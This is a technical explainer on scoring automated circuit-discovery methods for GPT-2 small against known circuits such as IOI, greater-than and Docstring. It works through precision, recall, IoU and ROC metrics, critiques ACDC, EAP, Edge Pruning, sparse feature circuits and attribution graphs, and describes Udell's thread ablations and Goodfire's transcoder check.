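| Hand-found circuit (IOI, greater-than, Docstring, Acronym) | Manual analysis with patching, ablation and other evidence | High: the model learned the mechanism in ordinary training | The circuit is incomplete, or in a different format from the method's output |
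| Earlier method's output on one prompt | One automated analysis, often without independent tests | High for the model, narrow for the behaviour | Both methods share the same error, or the structure is peculiar to the prompt |

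## Scoring how much of the known structure is recovered

To check recovery, researchers run the method on the same model as the reference circuit and count how much of that circuit it returns. But the same output can score 100% on one measure and 35% on another, and changing the settings can move a score more than changing the method.

### Running the check

The check has four steps:

1. Match the set-up to the reference. Use the prompts, corrupted inputs, measure of behaviour, type of ablation and definition of a node that the researchers used when they established it.
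2. Run the method to score the nodes or edges.
3. Choose the size of the circuit, or the threshold that sets it, before looking at the overlap with the reference.
4. Cut the list at that point and compare what remains with the reference.

A method's correct result can be scored as an error if the test set-up differs from the one used to find the known circuit. Wang and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit from 15 sentence templates. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested ACDC against that circuit using 50 sentences from a single template. If GPT-2 small needs an attention head only for the other templates, ACDC would be right to omit it, but the comparison would count the omission as a miss.

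The corrupted inputs can make part of the reference impossible to find. Some components of a Tracr model respond only to a token's position, which is normally the same in the clean and corrupted inputs, so patching them changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position information in the corrupted inputs before ACDC could recover these components.

Researchers sometimes have to ignore part of a discovered circuit to match the reference's definition of a node. For example, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) left MLP layers out of its comparison with the IOI reference because that reference covers only attention heads.

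Dead ends also complicate the fourth step. A list of high-scoring edges usually includes some that don't lie on any path from the input to the logits, and researchers normally remove them. When Hanna and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement, none of EAP's top 100 or top 200 edges remained, because neither set contained a complete path, and its top 1,000 shrank to 807. The reported size should therefore count only the edges that remain.

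### Precision, recall and intersection over union

Suppose the reference is the 26 IOI heads, out of 144 in GPT-2 small. A method returns 26 heads, of which 18 match.

Precision is the share of the returned heads that belong to the reference, here 18/26 = 0.69. Recall is the share of the reference heads that the method returns, also 18/26 because both circuits have 26 heads. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of matching heads by the number that appear in either circuit, here 18/(26 + 26 − 18) = 18/34 = 0.53. IoU is lower because its denominator includes both the eight missed heads and the eight wrong ones.

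When the sizes differ, precision and recall come apart:

| Heads returned | Matches | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 18 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 144 | 26 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Neither precision nor recall means much on its own, because a method can get perfect precision by returning very little and perfect recall by returning the whole model.

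Some heads will match by luck. If we draw 26 heads at random, each has a 26/144 chance of being in the reference, so on average 26 × 26/144 = 4.7 of them match. The standard deviation is about 1.8, so luck is very unlikely to explain 18 matches. Hanna and colleagues test overlaps this way, using the hypergeometric distribution to calculate the probability that a random set of the same size would match at least as well.

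But this random set is easy to beat, because it treats every head as equally likely to belong to the circuit. The Name Mover Heads, the Negative Name Mover Heads and the backups are all in the last three layers, so half of the IOI circuit is in a quarter of the model. Suppose the method also returns 13 heads from these three layers and 13 from the other nine. A random set with the same split would match, on average, 13 × 13/36 = 4.7 heads in the last three layers and 13 × 13/108 = 1.6 in the rest, or 6.3 in total. Matching the number of heads in each layer would usually raise this figure further. A method that merely favours late layers, where heads affect the logits most directly, would beat the uniform random set. To beat a random set with the same number of heads in each layer, it would have to pick the right heads within layers.

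Circuits for other tasks are an even tougher comparison. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small and found a node IoU of at least about 0.25 for every pair, presumably because the model uses some components for almost everything. Two of the tasks were to complete "Tirana, the capital of" with a country and "diamonds, and other" with a category. Their circuits had a node IoU of 0.58, higher than the 0.53 in the example above. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, since these circuits include MLP layers and vary in size. Still, a node IoU of 0.53 doesn't establish that a method has found the circuit for the intended task rather than a related one. Edge IoU separates tasks better, since it is often between 0.05 and 0.15 for different tasks.

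### Edges and the ROC curve

Before scoring edges, it's worth checking that the reference and the model use the same definition of an edge. The IOI circuit has 963 edges in the version Geng and colleagues use and 1,041 in the version Conmy and colleagues use. For the whole of GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges and Conmy and colleagues count 32,923.

Both gaps seem to have the same cause. Conmy and colleagues split each head into four nodes (query, key, value and output), which adds three links inside every head. Leaving out these links removes 3 × 26 = 78 edges from the circuit and 3 × 144 = 432 from the model. This gives exactly 963 and 32,491, so the 963-edge circuit goes with the 32,491-edge model. A method that doesn't score the internal links can reach a recall of at most 963/1,041 ≈ 0.93 against the 1,041-edge version.

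Researchers usually score edges with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They relax the threshold in steps to grow the circuit, and at each step they plot recall against the false-positive rate, which is the share of edges outside the reference that the method returns. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

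A method can have a high AUC but low precision when true edges are rare. Suppose that at some threshold it finds 90% of the true edges with a false-positive rate of 5%. That point looks excellent on the ROC plot, and any curve through it has an AUC of at least 0.855. But the method has included 867 of the 963 true edges and 1,576 of the 31,528 other edges. Its precision is 867/2,443, or about 0.35, so nearly two thirds of the edges in the circuit are wrong.

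This is because edges outside the circuit outnumber those inside it by 33 to one. For heads, the ratio is less than five to one, so precision in the earlier example was 0.69 even though the eight wrong heads amount to a false-positive rate of 7%, which is higher than 5%.

A precision of 0.35 is about 12 times what random edges would achieve, so the method has found some real structure. But a researcher using this circuit to work out the mechanism would spend most of their time on edges that aren't part of the mechanism. To reach a precision of 0.9 at the same recall, the method would need a false-positive rate of 0.3%, which is hard to tell from zero on a ROC plot. A precision-recall plot is better for scoring edges because it clearly shows the difference between a precision of 0.35 and one of 0.9.

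### Choosing a threshold

A ROC curve covers circuits of many sizes, but anyone who wants to study a circuit has to pick one size. ACDC does not determine the right threshold, nor does EAP determine how many edges to keep.

The threshold strongly affects which heads ACDC finds. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with a threshold of 0.0575 and got a circuit with no Negative Name Mover Heads. At about 0.004, ACDC returned 443 edges and included these heads, along with many others that Wang and colleagues don't list. Someone who tries both thresholds and reports the one that agrees better with the reference has used the known circuit to tune the method, which they couldn't do for a new behaviour with no reference.

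One solution is to return exactly as many nodes or edges as the reference contains. This conveniently makes precision and recall equal, but it relies on a size that nobody would know for a new behaviour. I prefer a rule that uses only the model, such as taking the smallest circuit that reaches a stated level of faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues did this with a level of 85% when they compared tasks. Another option is to tune the threshold on one reference, such as Docstring, and apply it unchanged to another. Whatever the rule, researchers should also report precision and recall at neighbouring sizes, since a result that holds at only one size is fragile.

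### What ACDC recovered

Conmy and colleagues set the pattern for later tests in 2023. They treated circuit discovery as a classification problem, in which each edge either is or isn't in the published circuit, and drew ROC curves by varying the threshold. Their references were IOI, greater-than, Docstring and two Tracr programs. On the three references from trained models, ACDC's AUC depended heavily on the settings:

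| Reference | KL divergence, corrupted activations | Task's own metric, corrupted activations | KL divergence, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

(An AUC can fall below 0.5 here partly because Conmy and colleagues joined the points on their curves pessimistically.)

In the settings of the first column, ACDC beat both older methods adapted for comparison. One trains a mask over the model's nodes and scored 0.82 on IOI. The other ranks nodes by a gradient-based estimate, essentially attribution patching, and scored 0.79. But switching from KL divergence to the logit difference lowered ACDC's IOI score from 0.87 to 0.59, a drop more than three times its lead over the gradient-based ranking. That ranking scored 0.84 with the logit difference.

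This complicates the advice to match the reference's set-up, because Wang and colleagues used the logit difference to establish the IOI circuit. Conmy and colleagues point out that a method that maximises the logit difference misses the Negative Name Mover Heads, because they lower it, and can return a circuit that does the task more strongly than the full model. These are good reasons to use a different metric from the reference's, but anyone who does so should report results on both metrics.

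ACDC recovered the circuits of both Tracr programs perfectly with zero ablation, but its AUCs with corrupted activations were only 0.68 and 0.20. This is probably because some connections in a compiled program carry the same value on every input, so only zero ablation changes them.

The circuits that ACDC returned at particular thresholds were far smaller than the references. On greater-than, it selected 68 edges, all of which belong to the published circuit. Since that circuit has 262 edges in the version that Conmy and colleagues use, precision was 1 and recall was 0.26. On IOI at the higher threshold, it returned nine heads, all of them among the 26. The chance of nine random heads doing this is about one in 18 million, so ACDC clearly found part of the mechanism, but it missed 17 heads. (The paper contradicts itself on whether the nine include any Previous Token Heads.)

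Later descriptions sometimes omit the recall. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, credits ACDC with rediscovering "complete circuits" for IOI and greater-than. It would be more accurate to say that ACDC rediscovered small parts of the circuits, with no errors.

Docstring shows how mistakes in the reference can lower a score. The researchers who analysed this circuit by hand listed eight heads. ACDC returned six heads, five of which were on the list, so precision was 0.83 and recall 0.63. But the researchers later added the sixth head because it improved their circuit, and two of the three heads that ACDC missed turned out to be irrelevant on these prompts. Against a corrected list of seven heads, the same output has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.86.

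### EAP and Edge Pruning

Later in 2023, Syed and colleagues used the same kind of test for EAP, drawing a ROC curve over all possible circuit sizes. EAP had the largest AUC on two of their three references, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third.

An AUC doesn't measure how precise an EAP circuit of a given size is, but the distribution of scores gives some indication of it. On IOI, edges in the published circuit tended to score further from zero than other edges, and only six edges outside it scored beyond ±0.25. Most of the potential false positives therefore have small scores, which is a reason to keep EAP circuits small.

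Syed and colleagues also tried running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. On Docstring, this recovered the circuit better than EAP alone. But it has two thresholds to set instead of one, so there are more combinations to try and more chances of getting a good result by luck.

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its clean and corrupted activations. Training adjusts all these numbers at once to keep the circuit's predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes most of the numbers towards 0. The method then rounds each number to 0 or 1, and the edges with a 1 form the circuit.

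Edge Pruning recovered the published circuits about as well as ACDC, with a slightly higher AUC on IOI and a slightly lower one on greater-than. Bhaskar and colleagues calculated these AUCs for nodes because they think the manual analyses identified only the important components, not the edges between them. They count a node as recovered if the discovered circuit keeps at least one of its edges.

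That rule is very lenient for large circuits. Each head in GPT-2 small has more than 400 edges. If we kept 443 edges at random, as many as in ACDC's larger IOI circuit, each head would have about six on average, and nearly all 144 heads would count as recovered. Recall would be close to 1 and precision about 0.18, even though the selection used no information about the task. A random set of edges, converted to heads in the same way, is therefore a fairer comparison than a random set of heads.

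Edge Pruning also recovered two Tracr circuits perfectly under zero ablation. The circuits have only 10 and 15 edges and come from the same two programs that Conmy and colleagues used, one computing the proportion of "x" tokens and the other reversing a list. ACDC had already recovered both, so they don't help us choose between the methods. Bhaskar and colleagues also used different settings for each program, with 720 training steps for one and 6,000 for the other, and describe the list-reversing program as tricky to tune. When the correct circuit is known and this small, there is a risk of tuning the settings until the method recovers it.

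Their most useful result for planning a recovery check may be how much Edge Pruning's circuits vary between runs. They ran the method 12 times on each of three tasks, changing only the random starting point. The circuits were almost equally sparse and equally faithful, but any two of them typically had an edge IoU of only 0.5 to 0.7. It would be unreasonable to expect a method's circuits to match a published circuit more closely than they match each other. A single run can also score high or low by chance, so the check should include several runs.

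### Recall at growing circuit sizes

The hand-found circuits are still used as references. *S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027) tested a new method against the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. S³martCirc learns which nodes matter while sorting them into those that mainly pass information along and those that transform it. Its nodes are attention heads and single MLP neurons.

Zheng and colleagues limited each method to 50, 100, 150 and 200 nodes, and plotted the percentage of the IOI circuit it recovered. S³martCirc recovered more than most of the alternatives, including attribution patching and its integrated-gradients variant. Only activation patching did comparably well.

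This percentage is recall, and they report it without precision. Recall can't fall when a circuit gains nodes and loses none, so part of any rise between 50 and 200 nodes comes from size alone. The reference has 26 heads, so a circuit that still has 200 nodes after dead ends are removed has a precision of at most 0.13, even if it contains all 26 heads.

Recall, however, is much harder to get by luck here than in the earlier example. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons besides its 144 heads, so 200 nodes drawn at random would include on average only 0.14 of the 26 heads. A circuit of 50 nodes can easily hold all 26 heads, so the size limit does not rule out perfect recovery. The vast number of possible nodes does make the search harder, but Zheng and colleagues go further and say that it puts perfect recovery out of reach.

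Counting every extra node as an error would also be unfair, because Wang and colleagues never searched for individual neurons. The sensible measure is precision among the heads alone, with the number of neurons reported separately. If a 200-node circuit included 20 of the reference heads, its precision would be 0.67 with 30 heads in total and 0.17 with 120. The second figure is slightly below the 0.18 expected from random heads. Recall is 0.77 in both cases, so a plot of recall alone would not show this difference.

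On Acronym, S³martCirc recovered four of the eight heads in the published circuit, a recall of 0.5. Its circuits for this task in GPT-2 small contained about 60 nodes on average, and here too recall doesn't show how many of the other nodes were heads.

S³martCirc has a setting that balances staying close to the full model's predictions against giving the right answer. Zheng and colleagues tried five values on IOI and found that 0.75 was best, both for the method's main performance measure and for the share of the reference recovered. They also used 0.75 for IOI in their main experiments on GPT-2 small. If the recovered share influenced that choice at all, the IOI circuit was no longer an independent test.

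## A worked check: recovering a causal thread in GPT-2 small

Some recovery checks are much less formal than counting matches against a published circuit. David Udell ablated the features of GPT-2 small one at a time on a single prompt and found several causal threads (chains of same-meaning features). Later, Udell and several collaborators ran a gradient-based method on the same prompt to see whether it would find them too, and judged that it passed. When they then tried to explain the model's predictions with the method, they mostly failed.

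### Ablating every feature on one prompt

In *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, Udell attached a sparse autoencoder with more than ten thousand features to the residual stream at each of the model's 12 layers. The autoencoders appear to be the ones Joseph Bloom released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*.

The prompt was "Copyright (C". GPT-2 small gives ")" a probability of 82.3% as the next token, and no other token reaches 1%. The search for the features behind this prediction went like this:

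1. Run the model on the prompt and save the activation of every feature.
2. Run it again with one feature set to zero, and record how much each feature in the next layer changes.
3. Repeat this for every feature in every layer.
4. Keep the largest effects between each pair of neighbouring layers as edges, and drop any edge that doesn't join up with another to form a longer path.

Setting a feature to zero subtracts its contribution ($f_i d_i$ in the earlier notation) from the residual stream. Udell did this at every token of the prompt. The rest of the vector stays the same, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so this error doesn't add to the measured effect. The method requires more than 100,000 ablations for a three-token prompt.

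Of the four resulting graphs, one consists of features for being inside parentheses, two of features for completing words that begin with C, and one of features for completing acronyms. Udell interprets the threads as running guesses about the next token, which the residual stream carries from layer to layer. The acronym graph strongly suppresses two features in layer 11 that one of the C-word graphs strongly promotes, as we'd expect if the two graphs represent rival guesses.

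None of the graphs reaches back to the embeddings. Udell suspects that attention layers write the threads into the stream. That seems plausible at least for the parentheses, because the "(" appears at an earlier token and only attention can carry information from that position.

Similar features in neighbouring layers may not be causally connected. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) linked features of Bloom's autoencoders across layers by how strongly they correlate, and its ablation checks showed that these links were often but not always causal. Udell's edges come from ablations, so they are causal on this prompt. It remains uncertain whether the threads have the right labels and have the same function on other prompts.

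### Ablating the threads on other prompts

To test a label, Udell picked a new prompt on which a thread of that kind ought to matter and set all of the thread's features to zero together. The control was to zero feature number 0 in each of the same layers instead. This is an arbitrary set of features, equal in number to the thread's. The table gives the probability of the model's top token and how many percentage points it lost:

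| Thread | Layers | Prompt | Top token | Probability | Loss, thread ablated | Loss, control ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheticals | 3–7 | "In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with" | ")" | 42.2% | 42.2 | 3.0 |
| Acronyms | 4–10 | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI" | 99.9% | 80.7 | 1.5 |
| C-words, shorter thread | 3–9 | "According to a new report from C" | "NET" | 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.8 |
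| C-words, longer thread | 1–10 | the same | "NET" | 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.9 |

The parenthetical thread does very well. Without it, the probability of ")" drops to about zero, and that of "(" rises by 32.6 points. The acronym thread does nearly as well. Without it, "DI" loses probability, mostly to endings that turn the F into an ordinary word. The largest gain is 19.4 points, for "irms", which completes "Firms".

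In the C-words results, ablating either thread removes "NET" (for the website CNET), but so does ablating arbitrarily chosen control features. The loss of "NET" is therefore not evidence for either thread, though without the controls these results would look as impressive as the earlier ones.

The two C-words threads differ in their effects on other tokens. When the shorter thread is ablated, "iti" (for Citi) loses all of its 10.4 points, compared with only 1.9 in the control. A full stop gains 29.2 points, so the model apparently stops treating the C as the beginning of a word, which is what ablating a C-words thread should do. When the longer thread is ablated, "iti" loses 4.9 points, less than the 6.2 it loses in the control. The biggest gains go to other continuations of the C, including "rain" (for Crain), which gains 5.2 points. Ablating the longer thread seems mainly to reshuffle the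 C-words, as the control also does.

The control features may have been barely active on these prompts, which could partly explain the small losses of 3.0 and 1.5 points. Subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing, because its contribution is zero. The controls did change the output, so some of the features numbered 0 must have been active, but we can't tell how many or how strongly. The thread's features, however, are in the graph because they were active and had large effects. A fairer control would draw many sets of features that are about as active as the thread's.

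Udell also tried two harder tests. One, a test of sufficiency, zeroed every feature except those in the thread. This wrecked the model's output, and Udell concluded that the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which the thread is the whole circuit, must be false. The result isn't very surprising, because the threads have only five to ten features, and zeroing everything else also removes whatever the model needs to process English at all.

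The other test was to ablate the threads on unrelated text. Averaged over hundreds of snippets from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the effects looked like noise. This fits the idea that a thread matters only in certain contexts, but Udell had hoped for no effect at all. Any effect means some of the thread's features were active on these snippets, so either the snippets included some relevant contexts or the labels don't cover everything the features respond to. Udell and the collaborators later wrote that the results become cleaner with a larger sample, but gave no figures.

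Two threads therefore have good support, one C-words thread has some, and another has almost none. All four come from a single prompt.

### Replacing the ablations with gradients

While Udell was working on this, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, described a way to build such graphs with much less computation. They worked with Pythia-70M, a model smaller than GPT-2 small, and trained autoencoders for its attention outputs and MLP outputs as well as its residual stream. Each feature at each token position is a node, and so is each autoencoder's error, the part of an activation that its features don't reconstruct.

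As in attribution patching, a node's score is the change in its activation times the gradient of m, the measure of behaviour. When there is only one prompt and so no corrupted input, Marks and colleagues estimate the effect of zero ablation instead. Zero ablation changes an activation a by −a, so the score is −a × ∂m/∂a.

Udell and the collaborators used this version on GPT-2 small, with the cross-entropy loss L as the measure. This loss is low when the model gives the right token a high probability. They wrote the weight of a feature with activation f as

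$$f\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}$$

which is the formula for zero ablation with the sign reversed. It estimates how much the feature adds to the loss by being active, so a negative weight belongs to a feature that helps the prediction. They kept the features with the largest absolute weights, so the sign doesn't affect which ones end up in the graph.

An edge from an upstream feature u to a downstream feature d measures how much u contributes by changing d. For zero ablation, the formula that Marks and colleagues use for neighbouring components comes to

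$$-u\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}$$

Suppose u has an activation of 2, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d lowers the loss by 0.3. Ablating u would lower d by 1 and so raise the loss by 0.3. The edge weight has the opposite sign, as the node weights do, so it is −0.3, which means u helps the prediction through d.

A few backward passes give all the gradients, so the method needs far fewer than 100,000 ablations. But Marks and colleagues found that a single gradient underestimates the effects of nodes in the first MLP layer and the early layers of the residual stream. In their experiments, they therefore average the gradient over ten points between the two activations. EAP-IG blends the whole clean prompt with the whole corrupted one, whereas this version changes the activations of interest directly and leaves the earlier parts of the model on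 the clean input. Udell and collaborators' formulas use only the single gradient. If GPT-2 small behaves like Pythia-70M in this respect, their graphs will tend to miss early features.

Results from Marks and colleagues also suggest how large a feature circuit has to be. Leaving aside the earliest layers, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject–verb agreement, but an 86-node circuit for one type of sentence had a faithfulness of only 0.21. A thread of five or ten features therefore probably won't account for a prediction alone.

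### Correcting for paths counted twice

An edge's weight should measure only the direct effect of one node on another, but a gradient also includes effects that pass through the nodes in between. Suppose each unit of A directly raises C by 2 and B by 4, and each unit of B raises C by 3. The gradient of C with respect to A is then 2 + 4 × 3 = 14. If the graph also has edges from A to B and from B to C, an A-to-C weight based on 14 would count the path through B twice.

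Marks and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the product of the gradients along the indirect path. Here that is 12, which leaves the direct effect of 2. The corrected weight of an edge from u to d is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\left(\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}-\sum_{v}\frac{\partial d}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\right)(u' - u)$$

where u′ is the activation of u on the corrupted input, or 0 for zero ablation, and the sum runs over every node v between u and d.

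This works in Pythia-70M because the attention and MLP parts of each layer run in parallel, so neither reads the other's output. In GPT-2 small, the MLP layer reads the output of the attention heads in the same layer, and the formula can subtract too much. Let A be a feature in the residual stream, B a feature in the attention output, C a feature in the MLP output, and D a feature in the residual stream one layer later. Suppose a unit increase in each feature directly raises every later feature by 1. There are four paths from A to D, so the full gradient is 4, and the direct effect is 1. The product for B is 1 × 2 = 2, because B affects D both directly and through C. The product for C is also 2, because A affects C both directly and through B. Subtracting both products from the full gradient leaves 0 instead of 1, because both include the path from A through B and then C to D.

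Udell and collaborators allow for this by listing the three indirect paths from A to D separately in their notes on the correction. Subtracting each path once gives the right answer. The later version of the method, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, avoids the subtraction. It computes the gradient of d with respect to u while holding all the nodes between them constant, which leaves only the direct effect, whatever order the components run in.

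### What the check tested

Udell and collaborators ran the gradient method on "Copyright (C", using only the autoencoders on the residual stream. The method's top highlight was a C-words thread that the ablations had also found. They admitted that the graph was hard to read, but counted the check as passed because the two methods had at least one structure in common.

The match is some evidence against a serious bug, such as reading activations from the wrong layer, which would probably have prevented it. An earlier result also gave some reason to expect gradients to work here. Udell had scaled one feature in layer 3 by a range of factors and found that its effect on a feature in layer 4 changed almost linearly, apart from a single jump. A gradient should estimate an effect like that well, although this is one edge out of a great many.

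But the recovered thread is one of the two C-words threads, whose ablations were the hardest to distinguish from their controls. Udell and collaborators don't specify which one. If it was the longer one, the method recovered a structure for which there was hardly any evidence beyond the original prompt.

The standard for passing was also very low, since finding one thread out of four, a recall of 0.25, was enough. They reported no precision and hadn't fixed in advance how many threads the method had to find. The parenthetical thread would have been a much better target, since it had a convincing control and the model predicted ")". A C-words thread supports other continuations, so it probably works against that prediction. It can still rank first because the method ranks features by absolute weight, but then the highlight doesn't explain why the model predicted ")".

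It's also possible that the gradients contributed little to the match. A feature's weight is its activation times a gradient, and Udell describes the threads as a few features with high activations, so a ranking by activation alone might have put the same thread near the top. Checking this would have taken very little work. Both analyses also used the same model, prompt and autoencoders, and measured effects relative to zero, so their agreement can't reveal a fault in any of these.

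Finally, the check did not test the whole method. It used autoencoders only on the residual stream, so the graph had no nodes between one layer and the next, and there was no double counting to correct. The main experiment needed the correction because it added autoencoders for the attention and MLP outputs. A mistake in the correction, or a poor autoencoder for one of these outputs, would not have affected the check.

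### Five prompts

Udell and the collaborators then ran the full method on five prompts. For each prompt, they took the feature with the largest weight for the next token and looked at which tokens it promotes:

| Prompt | Model's top next token | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| "Copyright (C" | ")" (82%) | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" | "Jordan" (81%) | Surnames of various Michaels |
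| "Make America Great" | "Again" (95%) | Capitalised transition words |
| "To be or not to be, that is the" | "question" (6%) | "Question" |
| "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" | "hello" (9%) | Code |

They counted only the first and fourth as correct predictions of the model's top token. They argue that a circuit should make sense all the way back from the output. If the last node doesn't explain the prediction, the nodes behind it can't either, because they affect the output through that node.

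This is a bit too strict, because a prediction can depend on several features. Suppose one feature adds 3 to the logits of "Jordan" and "Jackson", the surnames of two famous Michaels, and another adds 2 to the logits of "Jordan" and "Bryant", both basketball players. "Jordan" then gets 5, "Jackson" 3 and "Bryant" 2. Together the two features explain the answer, although neither would single it out alone. A feature for the surnames of Michaels is a sensible part of such an explanation, so I would give the second prompt half a mark. It is hard to make the same case for a code feature that ranks first when the model is about to output "hello".

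The upstream edges are more damaging to the method. Udell and collaborators counted two prompts as successes, and for each they looked up the strongest edge into the top feature from each kind of component just before it. For the closing-parentheses feature, two of these edges came from features with no clear meaning and one from a feature for casual exclamations. For the question feature, they came from the same exclamation feature, one of the same unclear features, and another unclear feature.

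Two of the three strongest upstream features are the same for ")" as for "question". These two can't explain why the model answers the two prompts differently. They may be very active on many kinds of text, which would give them large weights nearly everywhere.

The result for the closing-parentheses feature is particularly awkward because it comes from the same prompt on which the method had passed its check. The ablations had found a chain of parenthetical features there, each sustaining the next, yet none of the strongest edges into the closing-parentheses feature came from another parenthetical feature. The two results don't quite contradict each other, since the thread that Udell ablated ended at layer 7 and the closing-parentheses feature may come several layers later. But comparing the edges into this feature would have revealed the problem before the main experiment began, whereas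 looking for a familiar thread did not.

Unclear labels might account for some of the trouble. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* identified some wrong labels by comparing features with their neighbours in other layers. The same comparison might show what the unclear features represent, but it wouldn't make them more specific to one prediction.

Udell and the collaborators did find some useful results. Ablating a thread with a clear meaning usually has sensible effects, and searching a graph often turns up an informative node, such as an attention layer that mattered a great deal for a particular token. But they object that this amounts to picking out the parts that make sense. They wanted to know why the model writes what it does into the residual stream, and they couldn't tell from the graphs.

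### Why the graphs didn't explain the predictions

They blame the autoencoders, each of which approximates the model's activations at a single point, and conclude that these local approximations can't be combined into a full explanation. They think working circuits probably need approximations that span layers, such as the cross-layer transcoders that Anthropic had recently used to explain how its model Claude adds two-digit numbers.

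The evidence for this is thin. They did not run a cross-layer transcoder on any of the five prompts. They compare GPT-2 small completing phrases with a far more capable model doing arithmetic, and the two projects also differ in how they compute and select edges. Any of these differences could explain the success with addition.

The lack of a corrupted prompt is one of several other explanations that need ruling out first. Marks and colleagues also used local autoencoders, but their agreement circuits come from pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, averaged over many examples. In those circuits, they could identify features that detect the subject's number and later features that promote the matching verb form. With zero ablation on a single prompt, there is no second sentence to cancel out shared features, so a feature that is very active on any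 English text can dominate the graph.

The autoencoders' errors are another candidate. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream from their circuits, performance dropped sharply, so these errors carry information that the model uses. Udell and collaborators describe their circuits as sets of features and don't mention error nodes. If they left error nodes out, their explanation may have been incomplete.

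The fault could also be in how the method selects features. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report, also uses autoencoders on the residual stream, and only at some layers. But it trains a mask to select features, and reports that this finds circuits much more effectively than keeping every feature whose attribution score exceeds a threshold. This suggests that local autoencoders can support better circuits than Udell and collaborators found with them, although a more effective circuit isn't necessarily understandable.

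An experiment could distinguish between these explanations without a larger model. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes cross-layer transcoders that the company trained for GPT-2 small. Running one on the same five prompts, alongside the local autoencoders with error nodes and a trained mask, would show whether the graphs become readable only when the features extend across layers.

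## A second check: the greater-than computation seen through transcoders

Goodfire ran its own recovery check on the greater-than task, using its cross-layer transcoders and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The task suits the method because much of the comparison happens in MLP layers, which transcoders replace. The match with the known circuit was partial, and interpreting it depends on what the method computes and assumes.

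### Building an attribution graph

The method comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. It describes what a model does on one prompt as a graph of transcoder features, called an attribution graph:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of all the model's MLP layers with few active features.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. The result is a replacement model.
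3. Run the original model on the prompt. At every layer and token, record the difference between the MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's, and add it to the replacement model as a constant, the error term.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values from the same run.
5. Compute the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error term on every later feature and on the logits.
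6. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges that matter most for the output.

Without steps 3 and 4, the replacement model is a poor copy of the original. When it used the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of a set of test prompts that excluded easy ones. Adding the error terms and the freezing makes its activations and logits match the original's exactly on the chosen prompt.

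The freezing also makes the direct effects linear. The total input to a feature t is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node s, and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much one unit of s adds to t's input, either directly through the residual stream or by way of the frozen attention heads. Each product is the weight of one edge. EAP estimates an effect from a slope, whereas these edges are exact as long as attention and normalisation stay fixed.

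The only nonlinearity left is the feature's own activation function, which outputs zero when the total input is too low. Suppose a feature receives 4 from a start-year feature, 1 from a feature for wars and −2 from an error term, so its total input is 3. Without the start-year feature, the total would be −1. The activation can't go below zero, so it would fall by only 3, even though the start-year feature contributed 4.

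For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to 1. In the example, the shares are 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. With these shares in a matrix N, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

If the feature in the example supplies half of a logit's input, the start-year feature has an influence of 4/7 × 1/2 = 2/7 on the logit through this path. By default, the method keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, which typically removes nine nodes in ten. Because the method uses absolute values, two strong paths both count as influential even if they cancel.

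### What freezing and error terms leave out

An attribution graph can show that an attention head moved information, but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it omits the interesting step, in which the model matches the two occurrences of "Aunt" to find what to copy.

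IOI would therefore be a poor reference for this method. The S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend, so the graph could trace how "Mary" is copied but not why the model predicts "Mary" over "John". Less is lost for greater-than, because the graph can still show what the MLP layers do with the start year, even though it can't show why the heads attend to it.

Error terms are a more general problem. They affect later nodes but have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. On an obfuscated request for malware, Ameisen and colleagues found that almost all the nodes on the obfuscated words were errors, and they couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from.

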